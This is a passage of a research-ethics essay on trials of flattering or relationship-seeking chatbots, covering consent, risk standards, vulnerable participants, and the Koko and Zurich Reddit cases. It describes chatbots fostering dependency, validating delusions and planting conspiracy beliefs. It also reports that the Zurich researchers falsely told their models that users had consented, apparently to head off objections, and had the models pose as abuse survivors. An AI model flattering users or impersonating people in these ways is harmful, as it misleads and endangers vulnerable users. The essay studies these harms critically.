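Older research suggests that a short explanation may not be enough. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people made-up scores on a task, then told them the scores were fictitious. Those given good scores still rated their own ability higher. Explaining how such impressions outlast the evidence for them worked much better than the bare correction. Ibrahim and colleagues told all participants afterwards that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's approval and that it was not a real judgement. They didn't measure whether this changed anyone's mind about the quarrel, and labels with a similar message, shown during the conversation,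 had made little difference.

The conspiracy experiments are more encouraging. Everyone who had talked to a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving, and a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs that the chatbot had created. But false claims are probably the easiest kind of effect to undo, because a debriefing can correct each one with facts. Facts can't undo a month of growing attachment in the same way, or restore a friendship that a participant ended because a flattering chatbot encouraged it.

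A debriefing can do harm. A woman who has confided in a warm chatbot for four weeks may find it humiliating to learn that its warmth was one of several settings. For a man who is starting to suspect that unseen people are manipulating him, a debriefing would confirm that in this case they were. This is a strong reason not to deceive people prone to delusions, since neither silence nor the truth is safe for them afterwards. Where researchers have to tell such a person something difficult, they should do it in a conversation with a clinician, not on a final web page.

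### Understanding and capacity

A participant may understand the consent form on the first day and then lose that understanding because of the version of the chatbot she is given. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious and has feelings. Someone who agreed to take part because "it's only a program" may no longer believe that by the end. If researchers want her continuing consent, they need to ask again during the trial, using a couple of plain questions about what she thinks the chatbot is and why it is friendly to her.

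Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether someone has it. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, whose work underlies the most widely used capacity interviews, divide it into four abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. In a flattery trial, appreciation is the ability participants are most likely to lack. A man may correctly repeat that some chatbots in the study praise everybody and still be certain that his own praises him because he is a genius. An interviewer who only asks him to repeat the facts will miss this.

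Many people with serious mental illness can consent. In 2000, William Carpenter and colleagues tested how well people with schizophrenia understood a hypothetical study. The patients at first did worse than healthy volunteers, but after extra teaching they did about as well. So researchers should try explaining a study better before they exclude someone for a low score. Suicidal thoughts don't by themselves remove the capacity to consent. But someone who doesn't expect to be alive next month may accept a risk because she no longer cares what happens to her, so the interviewer should ask whether she knows about the risk and why she accepts it.

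Capacity can also change after the interview. A person with bipolar disorder may agree while well and become manic in the third week, perhaps partly because of the chatbot. If she can no longer reconsider her consent, it is a poor reason to keep giving her a version that may be making her worse. While she is still well, researchers can agree with her on which signs should end her participation and whom they may call. Stopping a suspect version of a chatbot usually deprives a participant of much less than stopping treatment in a drug trial, so researchers can act on weaker evidence. They should still expect somebody who has become attached to that version to object.

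Researchers who study minors normally need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. Chatbots complicate both. A lonely 15-year-old may use one because he can discuss things he hides from his parents, and a request for their permission could expose his depression or his sexuality. But if no parent is asked, the only adult judging the risk is a researcher who wants the data. Velez and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting registered voters, so their results may not apply to teenagers.

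### Agreeing through terms of service

Companies sometimes treat users' acceptance of the terms of service as consent to an experiment, as Facebook did for its experiment on emotions. Two tests by Koko, which offers mental health support online, show what such consent means in practice when users are in distress.

Koko lets people ask each other for help. In October 2022, it let helpers have GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received help this way, in some 30,000 messages. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, then wrote on Twitter that the approach stopped working when "people" found out that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that he had experimented on distressed people without telling them, and Edwards's *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* reported it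 that way.

Morris said readers had misunderstood him. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that the "people" he had mentioned were himself and his team, that Koko had described the feature when users signed up, and that each message carried a note that its writer had collaborated with "Koko Bot". If so, Koko did not deceive its users. But the helper chose whether to use the AI, and the person asking for help found out from a note on a reply that had already arrived. No ethics review board had looked at the test. John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted by Gizmodo, argued that anyone testing technology outside standard care should be "overly" open about it, because people who seek such support are vulnerable.

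Koko's other experiment was a randomised trial, described in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023). The participants were aged 18 to 25 and were referred by social media platforms because they seemed to be in crisis. A scripted chatbot asked them what they were struggling with. Those at risk then received either the number of a crisis hotline, the usual response, or a one-minute exercise that helped them make a safety plan and also pointed them to a hotline. Ten minutes later, those who did the exercise felt less hopeless, by 0.35 standard deviations, and 78% of them reported using the resources they had been given, compared with 39% of the others.

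The young people had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned research. That agreement falls short on all four elements of consent. The information was deep in a long document, few people read such documents, these users were in a crisis that may have impaired their judgement, and refusing meant going without the help offered. The university's review board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects, because Koko ran the trial and the academics only analysed anonymised data. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called treating suicidal people this way inexcusable.

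Morris replied that asking for further consent at that moment would have driven many people away from help, and that platforms normally do less for such users and never check whether it works. This is a serious defence, because everyone in the trial got at least the usual hotline and so nobody was worse off than they would have been without the trial. The failure of consent was bad, but it did not expose anyone to a version that the researchers suspected of doing harm. A company that tested a more flattering chatbot on the same users could not use this defence.

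Even so, Koko had options between a full consent form and a privacy policy. It could have shown one sentence, such as "We are comparing two kinds of help, and both include a hotline number", with a button for people who wanted the hotline without joining the study. It could also have asked users a day later, when they were calmer, for permission to use their answers.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

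The University of Zurich researchers whose language models posed as members of r/changemyview defended their study by arguing that it required secrecy and that its subject was important. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they also pointed out that people already come to the forum to hear arguments against their own views, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university agreed that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal.

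The argument about the setting has some force, because somebody who posts an opinion and asks strangers to change it has agreed to persuasion. But members had agreed to be persuaded by people who were supposed to be speaking for themselves. The models wrote as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. A survivor who replied with her own story would have been confiding in a machine as part of a study she didn't know about. Checking the comments for harmful content would not have caught this, because the harm came from the false identities.

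The research also didn't need that much concealment. Researchers answered a similar question in persuasion experiments with consenting participants who didn't know whether they faced a human or an AI. The Zurich team could reply that paid participants behave differently from people on a real forum, and the gap that Velez and colleagues found between their two kinds of persuasion supports that reply. But Velez and colleagues also showed that researchers can study influence in everyday use on people who have agreed to take part.

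The researchers could also have asked the forum's moderators. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them in advance, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The moderators might have refused to allow invented identities, and the researchers could then have proposed a less deceptive design. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

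iAfrica reports that the researchers told the models in their prompts that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". If that is right, the researchers seem to have expected that the models might object if they were told the users had not consented.

Covert experiments in public places also make debriefing close to impossible. The team could identify the accounts that had replied to its comments, but not everybody who had read them. The experiment may also harm people who never saw the comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

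### What the public accepts

When researchers can't tell participants everything, they can ask similar people what they would have accepted. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to judge 12 descriptions each of chatbot studies. The descriptions differed in features such as the topic and how long researchers would keep the data. People were more willing to take part if the researchers asked for explicit consent and anonymised the conversations, and less willing if the researchers kept the data longer or gave more people access to it. Their willingness did not depend on whether a company or a federal body ran the model.

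The finding on consent is some evidence that asking people doesn't drive them away, although imagining a study at leisure is very different from being in crisis on Koko. The survey is less useful on deception. Alzughbi and colleagues varied how researchers handle data, not whether they secretly make a chatbot more flattering, and everyone who answered had already agreed to join an online study.

A more direct method is to describe the planned experiment in full, including what it hides, and ask people whether they would want someone they care about to take part and whether the researchers should be allowed to go ahead. If most say no, the researchers have good reason to redesign the study. A majority saying yes is weaker evidence, because those people can't consent for the ones who would have refused. A survey of typical users would also include very few people who have been through psychosis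 or mania, so researchers would have to seek them out and ask them separately.

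## How much risk may participants bear for the benefit of others?

Even when participants know what they are agreeing to, an ethics review board must judge whether the risk to them is reasonable. Suppose that the participants in the month-long trial of a warm and a formal chatbot are all lonely adults who are able to consent, and that the designers hide nothing from them. The designers expect the warm version to leave people more attached to the chatbot and no less lonely, and they tell everyone so. Research ethicists have several ways of judging such a trial, which can lead to different answers.

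### Whose daily life sets the baseline?

Boards usually start by asking whether a study poses more than minimal risk. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* gives the American definition: the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort must be no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. Its examples of everyday risk are walking to the shop and visiting the doctor. A board may relax some requirements for studies that meet this definition. Studies of adults who can consent may exceed minimal risk, but researchers have to justify the extra risk.

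The definition doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard. Ethicists have argued about this mostly in connection with children, who can't give consent themselves. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* separates the question of which children's lives should be the standard from the question of why the risks those children run should make similar risks in research acceptable. If the standard is the participants' own lives, researchers may expose people who are already in danger to greater risks. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* warns that a daily-life standard could permit large risks in a war zone. South African guidance avoids this by referring to life in a stable society. *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* rejects both the participants' own lives and those of healthy children as the standard, and proposes the lives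 of children who are not unduly burdened.

The choice of baseline matters in the trial of the warm chatbot. A woman who already spends four hours a night on a companion app would add little to her usual risk by talking to another warm chatbot for ten minutes a day. A board that used her own life as the baseline would call the trial minimal risk for her, although she may be the participant it should worry about most. A month of daily intimacy would be new to somebody who uses a chatbot only for recipes and spreadsheets. That less burdened life is the better baseline, because otherwise a company could raise the level of risk that counts as minimal by selling a more harmful product to everyone.

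If a research team tells its funder that attachment to chatbots is a serious harm, it can't tell its review board that a few weeks with a friendly chatbot are trivial. *Placebo Ethics* (2001) describes a similar inconsistency in drug research, where people dismissed psychological and social harms to participants while citing the same harms to show that the research was valuable. The team can argue that the harm is unlikely for any one participant but important across a billion users, as long as it has evidence of how likely the harm is.

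### When experts disagree

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, asked when a doctor may assign a patient's treatment at random. On the usual view, the doctor had to be in equipoise, meaning they had no opinion about which treatment was better. Freedman called this theoretical equipoise and argued that hardly any trial could meet it, because researchers who test a new drug normally have some reason to think it works, and even the first pair of results is enough to end equipoise.

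He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which depends on the views of the whole profession. A trial may go ahead if expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better and a successful trial could reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement. The researchers may firmly prefer one treatment, and may even want their own relatives to get it.

By this standard, the designers' low opinion of the warm version doesn't rule out testing it, because experts disagree about warm chatbots. Some think they ease loneliness, and others think they cause dependence. But the trial has to be large and long enough to change a sceptic's mind. A one-week trial of a hundred lonely people would probably be too small and short to do that, yet it would still give fifty of them the suspect version.

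Clinical equipoise is stricter in other ways. Where a trial has several arms, Freedman would remove any that experts agree is inferior, even if it would help researchers plot the effect of each dose. Experts must also disagree about which treatment is better for the kind of person in the trial, and he noted that results may settle the question for one subgroup before the rest. For example, clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's warmth helps lonely students, but hardly any would want a chatbot to agree with a man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him.

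Freedman didn't think consent could solve this problem. He argued that a competent doctor does not offer an inferior treatment, even if the patient would accept it. This argument is less convincing when the researcher is not the participant's doctor. A psychologist who gives people a chatbot has duties towards them, but they didn't come to her for treatment. The bioethicist Franklin Miller, among others, argues that even in drug trials, the equipoise requirement confuses research with medical care.

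### Is the chatbot a treatment?

Component analysis limits equipoise to the parts of a study that are meant to help participants. In *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research*, Weijer explains that a review board should separate treatments from procedures that serve only the research, such as drawing extra blood. Treatments must meet clinical equipoise. For the other procedures, researchers must reduce the risks as far as sound science allows, and the knowledge gained must justify the remaining risk. Where participants can't consent, Weijer would allow these procedures to pose at most a minor increase over minimal risk.

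*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* explains that the parts of a study are separated because the benefits of one must not justify the risks of another. For example, giving every participant a free eye test would not justify exposing them to a harmful chatbot.

The chatbot itself is harder to classify, because participants get the same messages whether the researchers offer it as help for loneliness or only to study its effects. In the first case it is a treatment, and the study is acceptable only if experts disagree about whether the warm version is worse. In the second, the researchers may use a version that every expert expects to be worse, provided that the knowledge justifies the risk.

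David Wendler and Franklin Miller criticised component analysis for treating equally risky studies differently. They compared two studies in which people with depression go without medication for the same length of time, one to have their brains scanned and the other to serve as the comparison arm of a drug trial. Component analysis can permit the brain-scan study and forbid the drug trial, even if the risk to the patients and the value of the knowledge are identical.

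Their alternative, the net risks test, treats both studies alike. A board compares each intervention with the participants' alternatives, including staying out of the study. If an alternative would be better for the participants, the difference is a net risk. The board then checks that the researchers have minimised this risk, that it is not excessive, and that the knowledge to be gained justifies it. Finally, the board adds up the study's net risks, because many small ones may be excessive together.

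Under the net risks test, if the designers have good reason to expect the warm chatbot to be worse than the formal one, or than no chatbot at all, the expected difference counts against the experiment, even if other experts disagree. But the test can permit a version that everyone expects to be slightly worse, which Freedman's standard would forbid in a treatment trial.

In *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), Weijer and the legal scholar Paul Miller responded that the test neither protects participants nor lets research proceed, that it doesn't define consistent standards, and that it can't explain how doctors may offer their own patients a place in a trial. The objection about doctors matters little when the researchers aren't treating anybody. The objection about standards is harder to dismiss, since a board that has calculated a net risk still has to decide how much is too much. Even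 so, the net risks test suits most chatbot trials better, because its result doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the chatbot a treatment.

### Thirty-five more people

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows the kind of harm a board might have to weigh. About 796 people were in the two relationship-seeking arms. The number needed to harm was 23, so about 35 more of them (796 ÷ 23) showed the dependency pattern than would have with the relationship-avoiding versions.

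Liking the chatbot less while feeling sadder at each week's parting is not enough to diagnose addiction. A clinician would look for someone who can't control a habit despite the damage it does, and a rising sadness score shows neither loss of control nor damage. A fifth of the people who used relationship-avoiding versions also showed this pattern, and it would be strange to conclude that they had become addicted.

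The estimate of 35 is also very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 8.7 percentage points for the increase in risk, which is between none and about 70 of the 796 people. The team also had at most four weekly sadness ratings from each participant, so it probably misclassified many people. If such errors were equally common in every arm, they would make the difference between the arms look smaller than it was.

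Besides, 35 is a net figure. If the warm versions pushed 60 people into the pattern and kept 25 others out of it, the trial would give the same result, although 60 people would have been worse off.

### When does the benefit arrive?

Many more people already use chatbots like these. Kirk and colleagues estimate that companion services such as Replika and Character.AI have hundreds of millions of users combined. Let M be the number of people who use a version similar to the warm ones in the trial, and let f be the share of them who get a less relationship-seeking version because of the trial. If the same number needed to harm applies to them, the trial prevents fM/23 cases of the pattern and causes 796/23, so it prevents more than it causes whenever fM is greater than 796. If M is 100 million, f only has to exceed about 1 in 126,000.

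Almost any trial of a popular product would pass this test, including a trial that did terrible things to its participants. A board therefore can't rely on it alone. The calculation does show that the benefit depends on f, which is zero unless several things happen:

- The researchers publish the result, or at least give it to somebody who can act on it. A company that keeps it secret can help only its own users.
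- Developers or regulators change products because of it. If a company would have toned down its chatbot anyway, the trial gets no credit.
- The change reaches people for whom the less friendly version is better. Commercial users may not react as trial participants did.

The trial could also make products worse, in which case f is negative. A company that wants customers to become attached could set its product's friendliness to the level at which attachment peaked in the trial.

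A board also has to use the same estimate of the harm's severity when weighing the risk to participants against the benefit to others. If the dependency pattern is only a passing sadness, the trial did little damage to its 35 participants, but the benefit of preventing each of millions of cases is also small. If the pattern is an early stage of something serious, both the harm and the benefit are larger. Before approving a trial, a board could ask the researchers to commit to publishing whatever they find, and ask who is likely to change a product as a result. "The findings will inform future design" is not a good enough answer when the trial may harm participants' health.

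### Studies that provoke psychiatric symptoms

Psychiatrists have faced a starker version of this problem in symptom-provoking studies, where researchers deliberately bring on symptoms to investigate what causes them. They have triggered panic attacks with infusions of lactate and given people with schizophrenia ketamine, an anaesthetic that can briefly make psychosis worse.

Franklin Miller, who sat on a review board at the US National Institute of Mental Health, was troubled by the idea of a medical professional making a sick person feel worse. He raised it with his colleague Donald Rosenstein, and they published an ethical appraisal, *Psychiatric symptom-provoking studies* (Miller and Rosenstein, 1997). In May 1998 Rosenstein defended such studies, within limits, before the commission that advised the US government on bioethics.

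In his testimony, *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, Rosenstein compared these studies with cardiac stress tests, in which doctors make the heart work harder to see what goes wrong. He also described a woman who became suicidal before each menstrual period. Her symptoms disappeared when researchers temporarily shut down her ovaries with a drug, and briefly worsened when they gave her hormones. The researchers wanted to learn how hormones affect mood, but the results also helped her gynaecologist decide which contraceptives to try.

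Rosenstein wanted researchers to use a dose just strong enough to produce a measurable effect. They should not take a stable patient off medication merely to provoke symptoms, and they should normally exclude people with a strong history of suicide attempts or violence from high-risk studies. Participants should understand that the study is designed to provoke symptoms and is not meant to help them. Rosenstein was much more comfortable recruiting people who were well enough to decide than people already in an acute episode.

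Several commissioners were not satisfied. Eric Cassell said that ethical guidelines are for when things go badly, so it was not enough that reactions were usually mild and short. Alta Charo distinguished most research, which carries a possibility of harm, from studies that cause harm deliberately. Rosenstein had said he knew of no published catastrophic reactions, but Alexander Capron pointed out that this means little unless researchers have looked for them. Rosenstein could recall only one long-term follow-up, of healthy volunteers a year after they had inhaled carbon dioxide to trigger panic.

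*Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research* (Lahti, Warfel and colleagues, 2001) supplied some of the missing data. At a research hospital in Maryland, 30 people with schizophrenia received a total of 90 infusions of ketamine. Twenty minutes after a medium dose, their psychotic symptoms were 30% worse than with a placebo, and by 90 minutes they had returned to their earlier level. Nobody had a serious adverse event, but one patient became more paranoid for ten minutes and declined further infusions.

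The team then compared 25 of these patients with 25 who had taken part in other research at the hospital. Follow-up averaged about eight months.

| Measure | Ketamine group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score before the research (higher is worse) | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| Symptom score at follow-up | 33.9 | 38.5 |
| Incidents recorded by staff, per 100 days | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Extra doses of medication, per 100 days | 0.9 | 2.8 |
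| Daily antipsychotic dose at discharge, in mg of haloperidol or its equivalent | 17.4 | 14.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Lahti and colleagues concluded that ketamine does not change the course of schizophrenia, which is more than their data can support. They acknowledged that the study was too small to rule out harm. Even if ketamine had a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious reaction in each patient, there would have been a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 patients. The staff who rated symptoms at follow-up knew which studies the patients had been in, and the ketamine group left hospital on a somewhat higher dose of medication. The higher dose may be due to chance, but it could have hidden some worsening.

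Such research can be slow to produce benefits. Twenty years later, in *The effect of ketamine on psychopathology and implications for understanding schizophrenia*, Beck, Hindley and colleagues (2021) still described the size and consistency of ketamine's effects on symptoms as unknown. They pooled the available studies to estimate both.

A trial of a warm chatbot is easier to defend in one way, because the researchers can hope that nobody is harmed. If they suspect the chatbot is harmful and turn out to be wrong, they still learn something valuable. A ketamine study of this kind fails if nobody develops symptoms, so its researchers have to want them. Charo's objection therefore applies less to the chatbot researchers, unless they recruit people precisely because they expect them to break down.

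The chatbot trial is harder to defend in other ways. Ketamine's effects on symptoms last less than two hours, and the Maryland patients were in hospital with staff nearby. A chatbot trial may last weeks, participants are usually at home, and a new delusion won't necessarily end when the conversation does. Rosenstein thought a 750th panic attack was less distressing than a first, because the patient knows what is happening. A young man who has his first delusion during a chatbot trial has no such experience.

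### Would participants meet the same chatbot anyway?

Researchers may argue that their warm or flattering version is no worse than what companies already sell, so the trial adds no risk if participants would use such a chatbot anyway. This argument resembles the defence of undisclosed A/B tests, and it has some merit. Weijer similarly argues that because intensive care patients are in grave danger whether or not they join a study, a board should consider only the risk that the study adds.

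But the argument assumes that participants would have used AI in a similar way anyway, which researchers need to check. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, two-thirds of participants had not used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and only about 12% had done so weekly or daily. The trial then paid participants to talk to a chatbot every weekday, and in some arms the chatbot was friendlier than the median commercial model and hard to tone down. Most of them would probably not have done this otherwise.

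Some trials could recruit only people who already spend hours with a warm companion chatbot, but the fact that they would have used one anyway is not a complete defence. The Tuskegee researchers were wrong to withhold a treatment they knew about, even if many of the poor men they studied would have gone untreated without the study. Similarly, a team with strong evidence that a formal chatbot is safer can't ignore that alternative just because companies do.

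The argument works best when nobody knows which version is better and no participant gets a riskier one than they already use. For example, researchers could let half of a group of heavy users keep their warm companion and move the rest to a more formal one. They would have to count the distress of losing a familiar companion as a risk, but they would not introduce anyone to the warmth they suspect is harmful.

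### Can helping others justify making someone worse?

Critics of these trials can argue that nobody may knowingly make a vulnerable person worse off for the benefit of others, however many would gain. This argument is attractive because, with 100 million possible beneficiaries, as in the earlier calculation, adding up benefits and harms could justify doing almost anything to a few hundred people. The argument is strongest when the participants can't consent. In that case, defenders of component analysis and of the net risks test largely agree, and would allow at most a minor increase over minimal risk.

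The best reply is that adults who can consent may choose to take risks for other people, as society lets firefighters and soldiers do. A woman who has recovered from depression may want to help find out which chatbots make it worse, and a board that always refuses to let her take part treats her as less capable than she is. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks*, start from the problem that nobody has a clear method for weighing participants' risks against benefits to society. According to *Should IRB role include risk benefit analysis*, they oppose setting any fixed upper limit in advance for people who give informed consent. A strict ban on making vulnerable people worse would also forbid giving a consenting heart patient a stress test that leaves him breathless for ten minutes.

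Whether researchers may knowingly give people a harmful version depends largely on how sure they are of the harm. If they are nearly certain that a version makes a particular group worse, they would learn little by giving it to more people in that group. If they only suspect it, they are exposing people to a risk, as medical research does every day. The hard cases are in between, when researchers know that a version is harmful but not how harmful it is or whom it harms.

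In those cases, a board could reasonably let well-informed volunteers accept a few weeks of extra loneliness or attachment that will probably pass, if the study's findings are likely to change products. It should not let them accept a substantial chance of psychosis or suicide, because the damage could be permanent.

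## Should vulnerable people be kept out of these trials or included?

A board that won't let volunteers accept a substantial risk of psychosis or suicide has to work out who would face that risk and whether they may enrol. The answers depend partly on what makes someone vulnerable.

### Fixed groups or changing circumstances

*Vulnerability in Research Subjects* (Kipnis, 2012) discusses American regulations that list vulnerable groups, such as children, prisoners, pregnant women and "mentally disabled persons". Kipnis, a philosopher at the University of Hawaii, objects that such lists don't explain what the groups have in common or what researchers should do about it. They also omit people who raise similar concerns, such as the homeless and the desperately ill. He replaces the groups with six questions. The examples in the last column apply them to chatbots.

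| Type of vulnerability | Question for the researcher | Example in a chatbot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Can she weigh up whether to take part? | She hasn't slept for three nights |
| Juridic | Does somebody with authority over him have their own interest in his taking part? | His professor runs the trial |
| Deferential | Might she agree while privately unwilling? | Her therapist invites her to join |
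| Medical | Did the researchers choose him partly because he has a serious condition with no satisfactory treatment? | Drugs haven't relieved his depression |
| Allocational | Does she seriously lack something important that the trial provides? | The chatbot would be her only company |
| Infrastructural | Does the research setting have the resources to manage the study? | He uses the chatbot at 3 a.m., when no staff are on duty |

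Kipnis treats each type of vulnerability as a reason to add safeguards, not a reason to stop. But he counts people as vulnerable only if something casts doubt on whether their consent makes the research permissible. That definition is too narrow for chatbot trials, because a man with a strong family history of psychosis may understand the risks and freely accept them, yet still be in more danger than other participants.

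The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna addresses both problems by describing vulnerability as layers. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that people can acquire and lose layers one at a time, and that several can overlap. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* adds that a layer leads to harm when something triggers it. Luna says in an interview for Edinburgh Law School that "different people receive the same stimulus in different ways" (*Episode 14 Transcript. Vulnerability as Layers Vulnerability Part 6*, 2021).

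This account suits chatbots well. A student might move to a new city, sleep badly after a breakup and talk to a chatbot for five hours a night. She belongs to none of the listed groups, but she has three layers of vulnerability that she may not have had a few months earlier, and a week of good sleep might remove one. If she writes something odd, a flattering reply could be a trigger where a formal one would not.

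Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and concluded that the companions intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. Interviews within one Chinese-language community can't establish this, but if the conclusion is right, the same chatbot could be good for someone one month and bad for them the next.

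### The case for exclusion

The simplest reason to keep vulnerable people out is that they have more to lose. Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* for including suicidal people in research, but even they would not enrol a psychiatric patient whom researchers suspect the study may significantly harm, even if the patient wants to take part. Some vulnerable people may also be unable to give valid consent, or may lose that ability during the trial.

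Fairness is another reason to keep vulnerable people out. Lonely people are easy to recruit for chatbot trials, because many already spend hours on companion apps and the trial offers them company. A company could use them to test how warm it can make a product whose users mostly have plenty of friends. This objection is weak against a study of how chatbots affect lonely people, since they stand to gain most from the results. But it does rule out recruiting them because they are convenient, for instance to test which jokes users prefer.

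### The case for inclusion

A trial that excludes the people a version of an AI is most likely to harm can make that version look safe when it isn't safe for them. Even if the researchers report the exclusions clearly, a company that releases the version will give it to everybody.

A vulnerable person who is turned away from a trial can still go back to a commercial chatbot whose effect on people like them nobody has measured. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of people who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In the same year, each had also had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, needed emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. The researchers found them through Prolific, an ordinary recruitment site.

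Exclusion can also deprive people of help. Kipnis recalls that during early trials of HIV drugs, prisoners complained that the rules protecting them barred them from the only treatments that offered any hope.

### What happened in antidepressant trials

Drug research shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of excluding vulnerable people. In *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials*, Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues (2018) compared safety data for 14 antidepressants, covering 40,857 patients. Around 2000, concern about suicide in these trials led companies to screen out suicidal patients more carefully.

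| Events per 100,000 patient-years | Drugs approved 1991–1998 | Drugs approved 2002–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides, on the drug | 644 | 26 |
| Suicides, on placebo | 471 | 174 |
| Suicide attempts, on the drug | 3,976 | 645 |
| Suicide attempts, on placebo | 3,538 | 523 |

The fall in suicides on placebo could be chance, because it is based on only five deaths. The other three falls are too large to be chance. Khan and colleagues think better screening may explain them, since suicide attempts fell on placebo too and the American suicide rate was rising at the time. They had no access to the trials' protocols, so they could not check how much the screening had changed.

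Nugent and colleagues argue that excluding suicidal people does not prevent suicidal behaviour in trials, because someone who is well at enrolment may be suicidal weeks later. The table suggests that exclusion prevents much of it, but it may do so only inside the trial. The patients whom researchers turned away were still suicidal, and once the drugs were approved, doctors could prescribe them to those patients.

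The trials also became less informative. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the suicide attempt rate in the older programmes was 1.1 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.7. In the newer programmes it was 1.2 times as high, with an interval from 0.4 to 4. The newer results therefore don't rule out that the drugs quadruple suicide attempts among the patients admitted, and they provide even less evidence about the patients who were excluded.

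According to the trial protocol *Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS)*, most treatment studies exclude suicidal people, and no randomised trials support most of the treatments that clinicians give them. Nugent and colleagues point out that cancer researchers, by contrast, regularly invite people with terminal cancer to join early drug trials and do not consider the research a failure when participants die.

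### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Researchers have to ask about suicide whether they want to include suicidal people safely or exclude them. Many ethics committees worry that asking is dangerous. In a 2015 survey that Nugent and colleagues cite, 65% of committee members feared that suicide research might worsen participants' risk.

The evidence on asking people about suicide is mostly reassuring. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm from asking. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The drop was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The questions may not have caused it, since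 people who feel unusually bad at first tend to feel better later anyway.

Frequent questions may be harder on people at high risk. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some high-risk participants said that repeated surveys on their phones had intensified or started suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to planning or an attempt.

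This research supports asking chatbot users about suicide before and during a trial, but it provides no evidence that a warm or flattering chatbot is safe for those who answer yes. Nugent and colleagues warn that participants may hide suicidal thoughts from staff if reporting any such thought means immediate removal from the study. Someone who depends on the chatbot, or on the payment, would have even more reason to hide them.

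### Whom chatbot studies have turned away

Recent studies differ widely in whom they exclude. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots that help users of Google's Health App prepare to see a doctor. It excluded people with known mental health disorders. Some participants discussed symptoms of excluded conditions anyway, so the researchers used a language model and clinicians to find those conversations and remove them from the analysis. Removing the conversations afterwards could not protect those participants, and it discarded evidence about how the chatbots had responded.

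*GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, turned away students with at least moderately severe depression or any sign of suicidal thoughts, and gave them a list of mental health resources. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) chose young adults with mild to moderate symptoms "for ethical reasons". By contrast, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot that required participants to have substantial symptoms of depression or anxiety, but excluded those with psychotic disorders, severe addictions or active suicidal thoughts.

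Some of these rules treat vulnerability as permanent. Veeva's *therapy and tech study*, a registry entry for a trial that adds a chatbot to ordinary therapy, excludes anyone who has ever been in hospital for suicidality. Someone who spent a week there twenty years ago and has been well since can't join, but the listed exclusions wouldn't rule out someone who became suicidal last week and has never been in hospital.

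Other trials barely screened participants. Fang and colleagues required only that people be over 18 and fluent in English. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the month, and they excluded data from people who missed the daily task for three days in a row. Someone who is becoming depressed may well stop doing daily tasks, so a trial can lose its most vulnerable participants even if nobody meant to exclude them.

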